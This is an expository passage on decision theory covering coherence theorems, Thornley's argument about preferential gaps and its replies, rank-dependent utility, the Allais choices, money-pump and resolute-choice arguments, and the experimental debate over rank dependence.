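The theorem assumes that payoffs are already utilities, that the agent can randomise, and that it values a coin toss at its average utility. Taking that average means weighting utilities by their probabilities, so the agent must already follow expected utility theory for coin tosses.

We can see how much depends on this by including the coin in the list of branches:

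| Option | Rain, heads | Rain, tails | Dry, heads | Dry, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) on heads, (0, 4) on tails | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The toss no longer dominates (1, 1), because (1, 1) is better in two of the four branches. An agent that doesn't average over coins can therefore keep choosing (1, 1). Carlsmith thinks the assumption that the agent averages is hard to avoid, because without it the mixtures don't fill in the triangle. Demski sketches a way to avoid it by including the coin in the branches and using another theorem to derive the utilities, but the agent then has to accept that theorem's axioms.

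The theorem also doesn't require an agent to act on its own beliefs. Carlsmith describes a farmer who values only apples. On a normal farm, planting apples yields ten apples and planting carrots yields none. On a strange farm, planting apples yields only carrots and planting carrots yields five apples. If the farmer is 99% sure that her farm is normal, planting apples gives her 9.9 apples on average and planting carrots gives her 0.05. Yet planting carrots is undominated, because nothing else does as well on the strange farm. It fits any weight of at least 2/3 on the strange farm, even though she thinks there is only a 1% chance that her farm is strange. The weights describe her choice, but she may not have used them to make it. An agent that picked (3, 3) because its worst outcome was better than those of the other options didn't use any weights.

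With enough strange branches, hardly any choice is dominated. Carlsmith imagines a world where the gods reward people enormously for stabbing themselves in the eye with a pencil. If that world is one of the branches, stabbing yourself is undominated.

An option can also be a plan for responding to news. The Arbital article *Coherence theorems* says that an agent with an undominated plan acts as if it starts with probabilities and updates them correctly. For example, suppose the weights that fit a walker's plan are 0.3 for "the barometer falls and it rains" and 0.2 for "the barometer falls and it stays dry". What she plans to do if the barometer falls affects her score only in those two branches, so she chooses as if she weighted rain and dry by 0.3 and 0.2, or by 0.6 and 0.4 after dividing by the total. The product rule for conditional tickets gives the same numbers.

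### Weights as exchange rates between branches

The theorem applies to one choice at a time, and different choices may need different weights. An agent that picks the option with the best worst outcome takes (3, 3) over (9, 1), which fits a weight on rain of at most 1/4. It also takes (3, 3) over (1, 9), which fits a weight on rain of at least 3/4. Neither choice is dominated, but no single weight fits both.

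If the payoffs add up, an agent that makes both choices ends with (6, 6), although it could have had (10, 10).

Suppose an agent takes (4, 0) over (0, 4) once, and takes (0, 2) over (3, 0) twice. It ends with (4, 4). The opposite choices would have given it (6, 4), which is better if it rains and just as good if it doesn't.

The ratio between two branches' weights is an exchange rate between the branches. With weights of 0.6 on rain and 0.4 on dry, for example, a unit in the rain is worth 1.5 units in the dry. When the agent takes (4, 0) over (0, 4), it gives up four units in the dry for four in the rain, so it treats a unit in the rain as worth at least one in the dry. When it takes (0, 2) over (3, 0), it gives up three units in the rain for two in the dry, so it treats a unit in the rain as worth at most 2/3 of one in the dry. No single exchange rate fits both choices, so the agent has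 made the same mistake Alice made with apples and oranges.

An agent that kept to a single rate would have ended with one of these totals:

| Weight on rain | (4, 0) or (0, 4) | (3, 0) or (0, 2), twice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2/5 | (0, 4) | (0, 2) both times | (0, 8) |
| Between 2/5 and 1/2 | (0, 4) | (3, 0) both times | (6, 4) |
| More than 1/2 | (4, 0) | (3, 0) both times | (10, 0) |

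With a weight of exactly 2/5 or 1/2 there are ties, but no weight leads to (4, 4).

The general result follows from applying the separation argument to the differences between what the agent took and what it refused. Suppose all the utilities are whole numbers or fractions. If no positive weights fit all of the agent's choices, then repeating some of those choices enough times gives a total dominated by the total from the options it refused.

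This depends on the payoffs adding up. Carlsmith points out that an agent's exchange rates can sensibly change with how much it already has. For example, suppose an agent wants the lower of its two totals to be as high as possible. After taking (4, 0), it has nothing if the weather stays dry, so it takes (0, 2) twice, which raises its lower total each time and brings it to (4, 4). The agent went wrong only because it didn't consider all three choices together. If it had known about them in advance, it could have treated them as a single choice between plans and seen that (6, 4) dominates (4, 4). The complete class theorem then applies to the whole plan, so one set of weights fits every choice in it.

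As with the market trader's prices, a high rate for rain doesn't prove that the agent thinks rain is likely.

### Savage's theorem

Savage's theorem starts with preferences between *acts*, which assign an outcome to every possible state of the world. In the version that Molnar gives, the seven axioms are roughly as follows:

1. The agent can rank any two acts, with ties allowed, and its ranking is transitive.
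2. When it compares two acts, it ignores the states in which they have the same outcome. (This is the *sure-thing principle*.)
3. Its preferences between outcomes are the same in every state, leaving aside events it treats as impossible.
4. Which of two events it would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
5. It prefers at least one outcome to another.
6. If it prefers one act to another, it can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act's outcome in one of them would not reverse the preference.
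7. If it prefers an act to every outcome that another act could bring, it likes the first act at least as much as the other. The same holds in reverse.

An agent that satisfies all seven postulates maximizes expected utility. Exactly one probability function fits its preferences. Its utilities are bounded, and they are fixed once a zero and a unit are chosen. The probabilities only have to be additive over finitely many events, which is the form of additivity de Finetti accepted.

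The probabilities come from comparing bets. If the agent would rather win a prize if it rains than the same prize if it snows, it considers rain more likely. To get numbers, suppose it considers all 1,024 sequences of ten coin tosses equally likely. Suppose also that it prefers a bet on rain to a bet on a list of 307 sequences, but prefers a bet on a list of 308 to a bet on rain. Then its probability of rain is between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.3. The sixth axiom makes such comparisons as fine as we like. This resembles the urn method, except that the equal chances come from the agent's preferences.

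Molnar notes that a person might reject Savage's sixth axiom because she would never bet her life against a penny, however good the odds. Carlsmith mainly objects that Savage, like Ramsey, requires the agent to have preferences about impossible combinations, such as a sunny day in the park if it rains everywhere all day.

Savage's theorem supports weights differently from Wald's. An agent that breaks one of the axioms has preferences that Savage considers unreasonable, but the theorem doesn't show that the agent loses anything. Some economists reject the sure-thing principle and propose ways of choosing that still never pick a dominated option in a single choice. Savage's theorem is persuasive only if we find the axioms convincing in themselves.

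### Thornley's case against coherence theorems

People who write about advanced AI often cite these results together as "coherence theorems" and claim that an agent will sometimes pursue a dominated strategy unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no such theorem exists.

He reviewed the theorems people usually cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem derive expected utility from axioms about preferences, and neither is about dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorem does involve a sure loss, but it restricts an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options, the agent prefers one or considers them equally good. The pairs of numbers in the rain example build in this assumption,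 because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

(The dispute is partly about words. Arbital also counts a theorem as a coherence theorem if it turns consistent choices into a mathematical structure, without mentioning any loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem qualifies in this sense.)

Completeness can fail even though an agent always has to choose something. In Thornley's example, an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it considered them equally good, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But it may still have no preference between those two. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. No utilities fit it, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar.

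Some philosophers have argued that such gaps can cost an agent money. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. It may swap both for the album, since it has no preference between them, and later swap the album for the egg alone, which leaves it a dollar poorer.

But the agent's preferences don't force it to make the second swap. Thornley suggests that it never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It has turned down the egg with a dollar, so it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. It doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so refusing doesn't go against its preferences.

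He argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what it will be offered and it can think ahead. Suppose it turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule would force it to act against its preferences if B were ruled out for being worse than A, and C were worse than B. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A, so an agent that thought ahead would not have turned A down. If the agent didn't know what was coming, the loss would show a lack of knowledge, not a defect in its preferences.

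Thornley's conclusion also affects the arguments for other axioms. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives arguments of this kind for all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. His arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so an agent with preferential gaps can resist those too.

### Replies and the role of the past

John Wentworth, a researcher who studies theories of agency, thinks critics pay too much attention to von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose theorem takes probabilities as given. He thinks the theorems that matter are Wald's, Savage's and their variants, which derive the probabilities. He summarises them as showing that a system either acts like an expected utility maximiser or wastes resources. This is a fair description of Wald's theorem if its conditions hold, but Savage's theorem doesn't involve resources. Wentworth acknowledges that the argument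 assumes there are resources the agent wants more of, and that we can infer its preferences from what it spends those resources on. He finds the argument persuasive because many different theorems support similar conclusions, and he thinks nobody has yet found the "real" coherence theorem.

Wentworth once believed that preferential gaps were harmless. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps has a reason to close them in advance. Their example is two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping.

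| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have a gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings.

In a simplified version, suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to start with anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If they use their vetoes, they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which gives John an average utility of 1.5 and David 2. If they agree beforehand to accept both changes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises John's average to 2 and David's to 2.5. If one offer is more common than the other, they can agree to accept it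 only some of the time, so that the chance of anchovy stays the same. After the agreement, their choices fit a single ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

Wentworth and Lorell present this as an informal argument and list several problems with it. For example, the friends must agree about which offers are likely, and they think ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade.

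Thornley replied that an agent that thinks ahead can get such gains without closing its gaps. If it knows that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it can make both swaps. If it can't see what is coming, closing a gap may not help. Suppose the agent must choose between the egg and the album, and two situations are equally likely. In one, the agent can later exchange only the album, for the egg plus a dollar. In the other, it can later exchange only the egg, for the album plus a dollar. An agent that takes the egg with probability p misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Committing to the egg or the album changes p, but the probability of missing an improvement is still 0.5. Commitments reduce this risk only if the agent can tell which situation is more likely.

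Another reply is that only choices matter. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), also by Wentworth and Lorell, considers an agent that moves between states and cares only about where it finishes. If it can reach every state from every other but always stays where it is, its behavior is optimal only if all the final states are equally valuable. The proof involves no trades and no one exploiting the agent. It also involves no uncertainty, so it can't show that an agent must use weights. An agent that is torn between the egg and the album, and so always keeps whichever it has, behaves this way. It hasn't wasted anything, and its choices look like those of an agent that values the two equally.

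In a 1988 paper, the economist Peter Hammond derived completeness from a rule for making choices. Grilo (2026) summarises the paper in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, and Hammond approved the summary. The rule states which options are acceptable at every point in a decision, and at least one always is. Only consequences matter, and the rule must apply to every finite sequence of choices and chance events. What is acceptable at one point can't depend on how the agent got there. Hammond proved that an agent follows such a rule exactly when it acts on a complete and transitive ranking that meets two further conditions. If small changes in the odds also never make an acceptable option abruptly unacceptable, the agent maximises expected utility.

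In a comment on Grilo's post, Anthony DiGiovanni objected that this shows only that an agent acts *as if* its preferences were complete. An agent may accept either the egg or the album because they are equally good or because it can't compare them. The objection holds for a single choice, but adding a dollar to the egg can distinguish the two cases, and Hammond's premises rule out the agent that can't compare them.

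To see why, suppose that the agent can take the egg with a dollar or move on to a choice between the album and the egg alone. It moves on, which is acceptable because it could end up with the album. Considered by itself, the later choice makes both the album and the egg alone acceptable. Hammond's premise about the past means that both must still be acceptable after the agent has turned down the egg with a dollar, so it is allowed to take the egg alone. Thornley's rule forbids taking the egg alone because the agent has already turned down the egg with a dollar. The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent may take into account what it has already refused.

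The same condition appears in *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026), a blog post that derives expected utility without assuming utilities or preferences. Its agent must sometimes choose a successor without knowing what choice the successor will face. If the agent always chooses a successor whose choices give each outcome the same chance as its own would, it must maximise expected utility. The proof uses a separating surface, as Wald's does, but it takes the chances as given, so it doesn't explain where an agent's weights for rain come from. The proof also requires the agent's behavior to depend only on the lotteries it is currently offered. An agent that follows Thornley's rule doesn't meet this requirement, since it may refuse the egg today only because it turned down the egg with a dollar yesterday.

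## Weights that total one but change with the ranking of outcomes

An agent's weights can always total one without being probabilities, even if the agent never chooses a dominated option in a single choice. This happens when a branch's weight depends on how its outcome ranks among the option's possible outcomes. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s, and it is the strongest rival to expected utility.

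### How to calculate the weights

List an option's outcomes from best to worst, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Take a weighting function φ that rises from φ(0) = 0 to φ(1) = 1, and apply it to the chance of getting an outcome *or anything better*. The weight of an outcome is the amount that including it adds to this number:

weight of outcome i = φ(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − φ(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁).

Take the coin toss between $100 and $90 again, with φ(p) = p/(2 − p) and dollars as utility.

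1. The chance of $100 or better is 0.5, and φ(0.5) = 1/3. Heads gets a weight of 1/3.
2. The chance of $90 or better is 1, and φ(1) = 1. Tails gets the remaining 2/3.
3. The toss scores 100/3 + 90 × 2/3 = 93.3.

This score lies between the two prizes, unlike the 63.3 that the same φ gave when the agent weighted each side separately.

The weights always total one because each φ cancels against the next when we add them up, which leaves φ(1) − φ(0). To see why the agent respects dominance, we can rearrange the score:

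score = uₙ + φ(p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁)(uₙ₋₁ − uₙ) + … + φ(p₁)(u₁ − u₂).

The agent counts the worst outcome in full, then adds each step up to the next outcome, multiplied by φ of the chance of getting at least that far. If φ of the chance of getting 100 is a third, a toss between 90 and 100 is worth 90 plus a third of the extra 10. Improving a prize can't lower the chance of reaching any level, and φ never decreases, so the score can't fall. If φ is strictly increasing, the score rises.

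These weights also correct a case that the 1979 version of prospect theory got wrong. A 40% chance of $100 plus a 40% chance of $90 scores 0.25 × 100 + 0.417 × 90 = 62.5, more than the 60 for an 80% chance of $90.

In Wakker's picture of columns, the new method applies φ to the distance from the left edge of the picture to the right side of each column, not to each column's own width. When two columns reach the same height and merge, their combined width is still φ(p₁ + p₂), so the area doesn't jump. If the better prize in the toss falls from $100 to $95 and then to $90, the score falls from 93.3 to 91.7 to 90.

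We would get the same weights if we started from the worst outcome. Wakker notes that an agent could do this by applying ψ(p) = 1 − φ(1 − p) to the chance of an outcome or anything worse. For the toss, ψ(0.5) = 2/3, so tails gets the same weight as before.

### One branch with two weights

If the prizes are swapped, so that heads pays $90 and tails pays $100, the weight of heads rises from 1/3 to 2/3, although its probability hasn't changed. In the original choice, splitting heads by whether it rains, with an even chance of rain, leaves its total weight unchanged, because the two parts get 1/7 and 4/21, which add up to 1/3. The agent breaks only the third requirement, that a branch keeps the same weight in every choice. Weights can therefore total one, and the agent can avoid dominated options in every single choice, without the weights being probabilities.

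The weights change only when the order of the outcomes changes. If heads pays at least as much as tails in every option on offer, heads always gets 1/3 and tails 2/3, and the agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser that thinks heads has a probability of 1/3.

The effect of rank-dependent weights is clearest when options rank the branches differently. A bet that pays $100 on heads and $90 on tails scores 93.3, and so does its mirror image. Holding half of each bet pays $95 however the coin lands and scores 95, so the agent prefers to hedge even though it values every dollar equally.

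The agent will pay at most 1/3 of a dollar for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. It will sell such a ticket for no less than 2/3 of a dollar, because selling makes heads the worse branch. A probability of one half lies between these prices, so nobody can use them to make a Dutch book against the agent.

Other weighting functions can lead an agent into a sure loss. With the function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to people's choices in 1992, a 1% chance of the best prize gets a weight of about 0.055. Suppose an agent uses this function and values every dollar equally. In a raffle with 100 tickets and a single $1 prize, it would pay up to about 5.5 cents for one ticket. If it judged each ticket separately, it would pay up to about $5.50 for all 100, which together are certain to win only $1. If it judged them together, it would pay no more than $1.

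### The main versions of the theory

Quiggin and another economist, David Schmeidler, independently introduced rank-dependent weights in 1982. Quiggin worked with stated probabilities. In 1987, Menahem Yaari valued each sum of money at its face amount and attributed all of an agent's caution to the weights, as in the coin example.

Schmeidler's version covers branches without stated probabilities. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both preferences, since the first requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. Schmeidler replaced φ(p) with numbers assigned to events, which don't have to be additive. For example, red could get 1/3, black and yellow 1/4 each, "red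 or yellow" 7/12, and "black or yellow" 2/3. These numbers fit both preferences. As long as a larger event never gets a smaller number, the agent still respects dominance.

Tversky and Kahneman used rank-dependent weights in *cumulative prospect theory*, their 1992 version of prospect theory. Its weighting functions give small chances of extreme outcomes more weight than their probabilities, so they can describe someone who buys both lottery tickets and insurance.

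These economists and psychologists mostly wanted to describe behavior. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), defended rank-dependent weights as a rational way to choose. On her account, an agent has utilities, probabilities and a separate attitude to risk, which φ represents. For example, with φ(p) = p², the coin toss scores 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 92.5. The agent still believes heads has a probability of one half. Its weight of 0.25 on heads reflects how much it cares about an improvement it has only an even chance of getting. If she is right, weights do not measure belief, and a rational agent can care about features of the whole gamble, such as its worst outcome or its spread.

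### The Allais choices

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky uses a version of the Allais choices to show what rank-dependent agents give up. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million. The second is between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million. Most people take the certain $1 million in the first and the 45% chance of $5 million in the second.

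Give nothing a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 1.2, and keep φ(p) = p/(2 − p):

| Option | Rank-dependent score | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 90% chance of $5 million | 0.818 × 1.2 = 0.982 | 1.08 |
| 50% chance of $1 million | 0.333 | 0.50 |
| 45% chance of $5 million | 0.290 × 1.2 = 0.348 | 0.54 |

The rank-dependent agent chooses as most people do, and would do so for any utility of $5 million between about 1.15 and 1.22. An expected utility maximiser can't choose this way. Yudkowsky points out that it should gamble both times if the extra $4 million adds at least a ninth as much value as the first million, and neither time otherwise.

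The second choice is the first with an added coin toss that leaves the agent with nothing half the time. Under the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory, this addition shouldn't change the agent's preference. If an agent prefers X to Y, it should also prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when it would get the same thing, Z, in the remaining cases. Savage's sure-thing principle is the corresponding rule for branches without stated probabilities.

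Allais's original choices, from 1953, show how changing weights produce the reversal. With 100 equally likely tickets, they look like this:

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | nothing | $5 million |
| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | nothing | nothing | $5 million |

A and B differ only on the last 11 tickets, and C and D differ in the same way. The sure-thing principle therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. Many people prefer A to B but D to C.

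The same φ and utilities fit these preferences. Moving from A to B, or from C to D, raises the utility of each of tickets 91–100 by 0.2. These tickets have a total weight of 0.053, so the gain is about 0.0105. The move also loses the million on ticket 90. In B this ticket is the only one that pays nothing, and its weight as the worst branch is 0.0198. In the second pair, where 89 other tickets pay nothing, the million on ticket 90 has a weight of only 0.0056. The loss is therefore larger than the gain in the first pair and smaller in the second.

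The usual defence of independence, given by the economist Paul Samuelson in 1952, is that only one branch can occur. A left glove is worth more to somebody who also has the right one, because she can wear both. But nobody receives the prizes on both ticket 5 and ticket 90, so it's hard to see how one could change the value of the other. Buchak's side can answer that the agent must choose before the draw, when every ticket is still possible, and that a guaranteed million is a feature of all the tickets together. I think this is the basic disagreement between the two sides, and no table of scores can settle it.

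### A switch that costs a penny each way

Yudkowsky argues that an agent with these preferences will end up with a dominated result. In his example, a switch has two settings, A and B, and starts at A. In one minute somebody will toss a coin. On heads, the agent gets nothing. On tails, it gets $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B.

1. Before the toss, setting A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million. The agent prefers B, 0.348 to 0.333, and pays a penny to move the switch.
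2. The coin lands tails. Setting A is now a certain million and B is a 90% chance of $5 million. The agent prefers A, 1 to 0.982, and pays another penny to move the switch back.

If the coin lands tails, the agent is two cents poorer than if it had left the switch alone. If the coin lands heads, the agent is one cent poorer and still has nothing. Leaving the switch alone is therefore better in both branches. An expected utility maximiser never pays both pennies, because the toss halves the scores of both A and B and so can't change their order.

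This objection is weaker than the one against an agent that swaps an apple for 0.8 apples, because that agent makes its mistake in a single step. Here each payment is sensible by the agent's own standards, and the agent loses money only if it pays the first penny without considering what it will do after the toss.

### Looking ahead

An agent that thinks ahead can avoid any loss by refusing to pay the first penny. It knows that it will want setting A if the coin lands tails, so paying to move the switch to B would be a waste.

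But an agent that foresees its own choices can lose money too. Suppose moving the switch is free, both before and after the toss, and somebody offers to lock it at B for a fee. Without the lock, the agent expects to end up at A on tails, so its prospects score 0.333. With the lock, they score 0.348, so it will pay any fee worth less than 0.015 on the utility scale. Yet it could have moved the switch to B and left it there for free. By paying to remove its later option, it ends up with less in every branch than if it had stayed at B without the lock.

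The philosopher R. A. Briggs criticized Buchak's theory in this way in 2015, arguing that agents who break the sure-thing principle can adopt a strategy that does worse than another available strategy in every possible state of the world. In a 2022 book, Gustafsson also directs his arguments at agents who reason backwards from their last choice.

A defender can deny that the agent could ever have stayed at B for free, since it knew that it would move the switch back. Given its later preferences, paying for the lock is the best the agent can do, just as someone who knows he will eat the whole packet can sensibly pay more for a small one. But this doesn't explain why a rational agent should have later preferences that it must pay to guard against, when it has learned only how a coin landed.

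### Keeping to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended another solution, which he called *resolute choice*, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent chooses the best plan for the whole sequence and then carries it out, even if it would choose differently when starting afresh. It pays one penny to move the switch to B and refuses to pay the second when the coin lands tails. It ends up with a 45% chance of $5 million for a penny, which is what it wanted, and no other plan dominates this one.

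So Yudkowsky overstates the case when he writes that failing to fit expected utility "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies." Hammond's theorem rules out the resolute agent only by assuming that the past makes no difference to what is acceptable now.

The drawback is that the agent turns down a certain million, for a penny, even though it would prefer the million if it considered only what could still happen. Gustafsson objects to resolute choice because it can require acting against one's own preferences at the time. Thornley's agent also looks back, but only at options it turned down itself, whereas a resolute agent has to care about what would have happened if a coin had landed heads, even after seeing it land tails. Two agents with the same beliefs, tastes and available options may therefore choose differently because one of them reached those options through a coin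 toss.

A resolute agent's choice also depends on when it made its plan. Suppose it planned long ago, when it thought it had a one-in-a-million chance of being offered Yudkowsky's first choice and would otherwise get nothing. For very small probabilities, φ(p) = p/(2 − p) is almost exactly p/2. Planning to take the certain million scored 0.5 millionths, and planning to take the 90% chance of $5 million scored 0.54 millionths. The agent therefore planned to gamble, and now it has to turn down the certain million. It takes the chance of $5 million in both of Yudkowsky's choices, as an expected utility maximiser would. If it starts a new plan today instead, it keeps the usual Allais preferences, but it needs a reason for starting today rather than earlier.

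### Uncertainty from the rest of life

A similar problem arises without any sequence of choices. Suppose the agent's career will turn out well or badly with equal chances, whatever it does with the money, and that a good career adds 10 to its utility. Its real prospects then combine the gamble with the career:

| Option | Outcomes, with probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 11 (50%), 1 (50%) | 4.33 |
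| 90% chance of $5 million | 11.2 (45%), 10 (5%), 1.2 (45%), 0 (5%) | 4.37 |

The agent now prefers the gamble. The certain million no longer guarantees a good result, because the agent's career could still go badly. The agent also prefers the 45% chance of $5 million to the 50% chance of $1 million (3.77 to 3.74), so the Allais pattern has disappeared.

The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised a related objection to Buchak's theory. The examples that make it attractive involve a few simple outcomes, but a theory about whole gambles should apply to everything that could happen to the agent. An expected utility maximiser avoids this difficulty if utilities can be added together, because a career independent of the choice raises every option's score by the same amount. Buchak has replied to Thoma and Weisberg, and to James Joyce, about the Allais preferences and Dutch books.

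Some people defend the Allais choices without giving up expected utility. They argue that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than winning nothing when no certain million was on offer. If regret lowers the utility of that outcome by d, the 90% chance of $5 million scores 1.08 − 0.1d, which is less than 1 if d is more than 0.8. The second pair of choices is unaffected. An agent with these utilities won't pay to move the switch either, since it can foresee the regret and count it from the start.

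The defence works when the regret is real, but it can't be real for everyone, because we could give the money to a charity and make sure that nobody ever learns what the alternatives were. And if we may add a feeling to the outcomes whenever a preference doesn't fit, no choice could count against independence. Yudkowsky accepts that certainty can be valuable for making plans, but notes that his agent has only a minute before the toss. He also accepts that feelings count, but doubts that a minute of feeling certain is worth giving up a good chance of another $4 million.

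### Do people's weights depend on rank?

Whether people weight outcomes by rank is a separate question from whether they should. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested it with lotteries that have three prizes. Take a 40% chance of some amount X, a 30% chance of $24 and a 30% chance of $18. Raise the $24 to $29, and ask how far the $18 would have to fall to cancel the improvement. If small amounts of money are worth about the same per dollar, the answer is

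5 × (weight on the $24 branch) / (weight on the $18 branch).

X is the same before and after, so its size affects the answer only by changing the ranking. The $24 prize ranks second when X is $30 and first when X is $21. With φ(p) = p/(2 − p), lowering X from $30 to $21 would reduce the weight of the $24 prize from 0.288 to 0.176 and the answer from $3.13 to $1.91. The weighting functions that researchers usually fit to people's choices give the best outcome too much weight, so they predict the opposite, an answer that is 22% to 46% smaller when X is the top prize.

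People's answers barely changed. For these probabilities, the average answer was $4.34 when X was the top prize and $4.32 when it was in the middle. Across the experiment's three sets of probabilities, the change ranged from −3% to +3%, and Bernheim and Sprenger could rule out changes above 7% with 95% confidence.

The answers did not respond to rank, but people were not simply using the stated probabilities. The same tasks showed a clear distortion when the probabilities changed and the ranking didn't. If the theory of rank-dependent weights were right, that distortion would mean that φ is on average about 19% less steep between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9, while the lack of any response to rank would mean that φ is equally steep throughout.

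In another experiment, people valued a lottery more once two nearly equal prizes became exactly equal. Their valuation should have dropped at that point if they weighted each branch separately, and should not have jumped if they used rank-dependent weights. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people weight each branch separately but also dislike lotteries with many outcomes.

Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, replied that the participants' answers didn't reflect preferences at all. Each participant faced 980 questions about nearly identical lotteries, and usually stood to gain only a 30% chance of a few extra dollars. They argue that people in that position find a shortcut, such as ignoring the prize that both lotteries share, and that someone who ignores that prize can't respond to its rank. Bernheim and Sprenger had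 also run a version without a shared prize and still found no effect of rank, but Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues thought that version was even more confusing. They pointed to two earlier studies, from 1997 and 2007, that took more care to avoid shortcuts and did find rank dependence.

Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger addressed most of these complaints in a later test, *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice* (2022). They recruited nearly 700 people for seven versions of the task, showed the lotteries as pictures and had people practise drawing from them. In six versions, each person made only nine decisions. Some questions had no shared prize, and some prizes were 4 or 16 times as large. Averaged over all versions, moving X from the middle to the top changed the answer by about 1%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

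In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, Wakker (2023) objected that Bernheim and Sprenger had mostly enlarged the prizes rather than the differences between them, and it is the differences that give people a reason to think. Only one version with real payments raised the improvement from $5 to $20. In that version, the answer was about 15% higher when X was the top prize, a difference roughly two standard errors from zero. Wakker took this as a hint of rank dependence.

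This result fits cumulative prospect theory poorly, however, because the usual weighting functions predict a lower answer, not a higher one. It could also easily be chance, given its size and the number of comparisons, and a version with hypothetical payments and an improvement of $80 showed no such effect. Wakker himself cites earlier experiments in which weights changed with rank in the opposite direction to the one prospect theory predicts, and he considers them more damaging than finding no change. He lists 59 published violations of the theory. He continued the dispute in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)* (Wakker, 2024) after the journal had closed it, complaining that he still couldn't check the data for the $20 version.

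His better argument is that the proposed replacement is worse. Suppose a lottery offers a 1% chance of each of 99 different prizes, all slightly above $1, and a 1% chance of nothing. Using Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, weighting each branch separately values this lottery at $6.90, more than six times its largest prize, while rank-dependent weights value it at about 90 cents. The evidence also doesn't clearly show that people dislike lotteries with many outcomes. In Wakker's count of studies, three mostly found this dislike, nine mostly found the opposite, and five found about as much of each.

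Rank-dependent weights probably don't describe how people handle a three-prize lottery, but weighting each branch separately can't be right for lotteries with many prizes. It's also unclear how well any of these theories explains the Allais choices. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues recently studied such choices over a wide range of probabilities and prizes, and found large differences between people that don't fit the leading alternatives to expected utility.

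Part of the pattern may come from mistakes. Suppose someone values $5 million at 1.05. Expected utility then favors the safer option in both of Yudkowsky's choices, by 0.055 in the first and half as much in the second. Random errors of the same size will reverse the second choice more often than the first, so a group of such people will seem to show the Allais pattern.

Researchers can try to avoid this by asking people to value each option separately instead of choosing between them. But *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) shows that this can introduce the opposite bias. If people's weighting functions vary randomly from one question to the next, counting which way their valuations lean can hide a real Allais pattern. By its calculation, this was true in 10 of the 15 cases in an earlier experiment that used such valuations.
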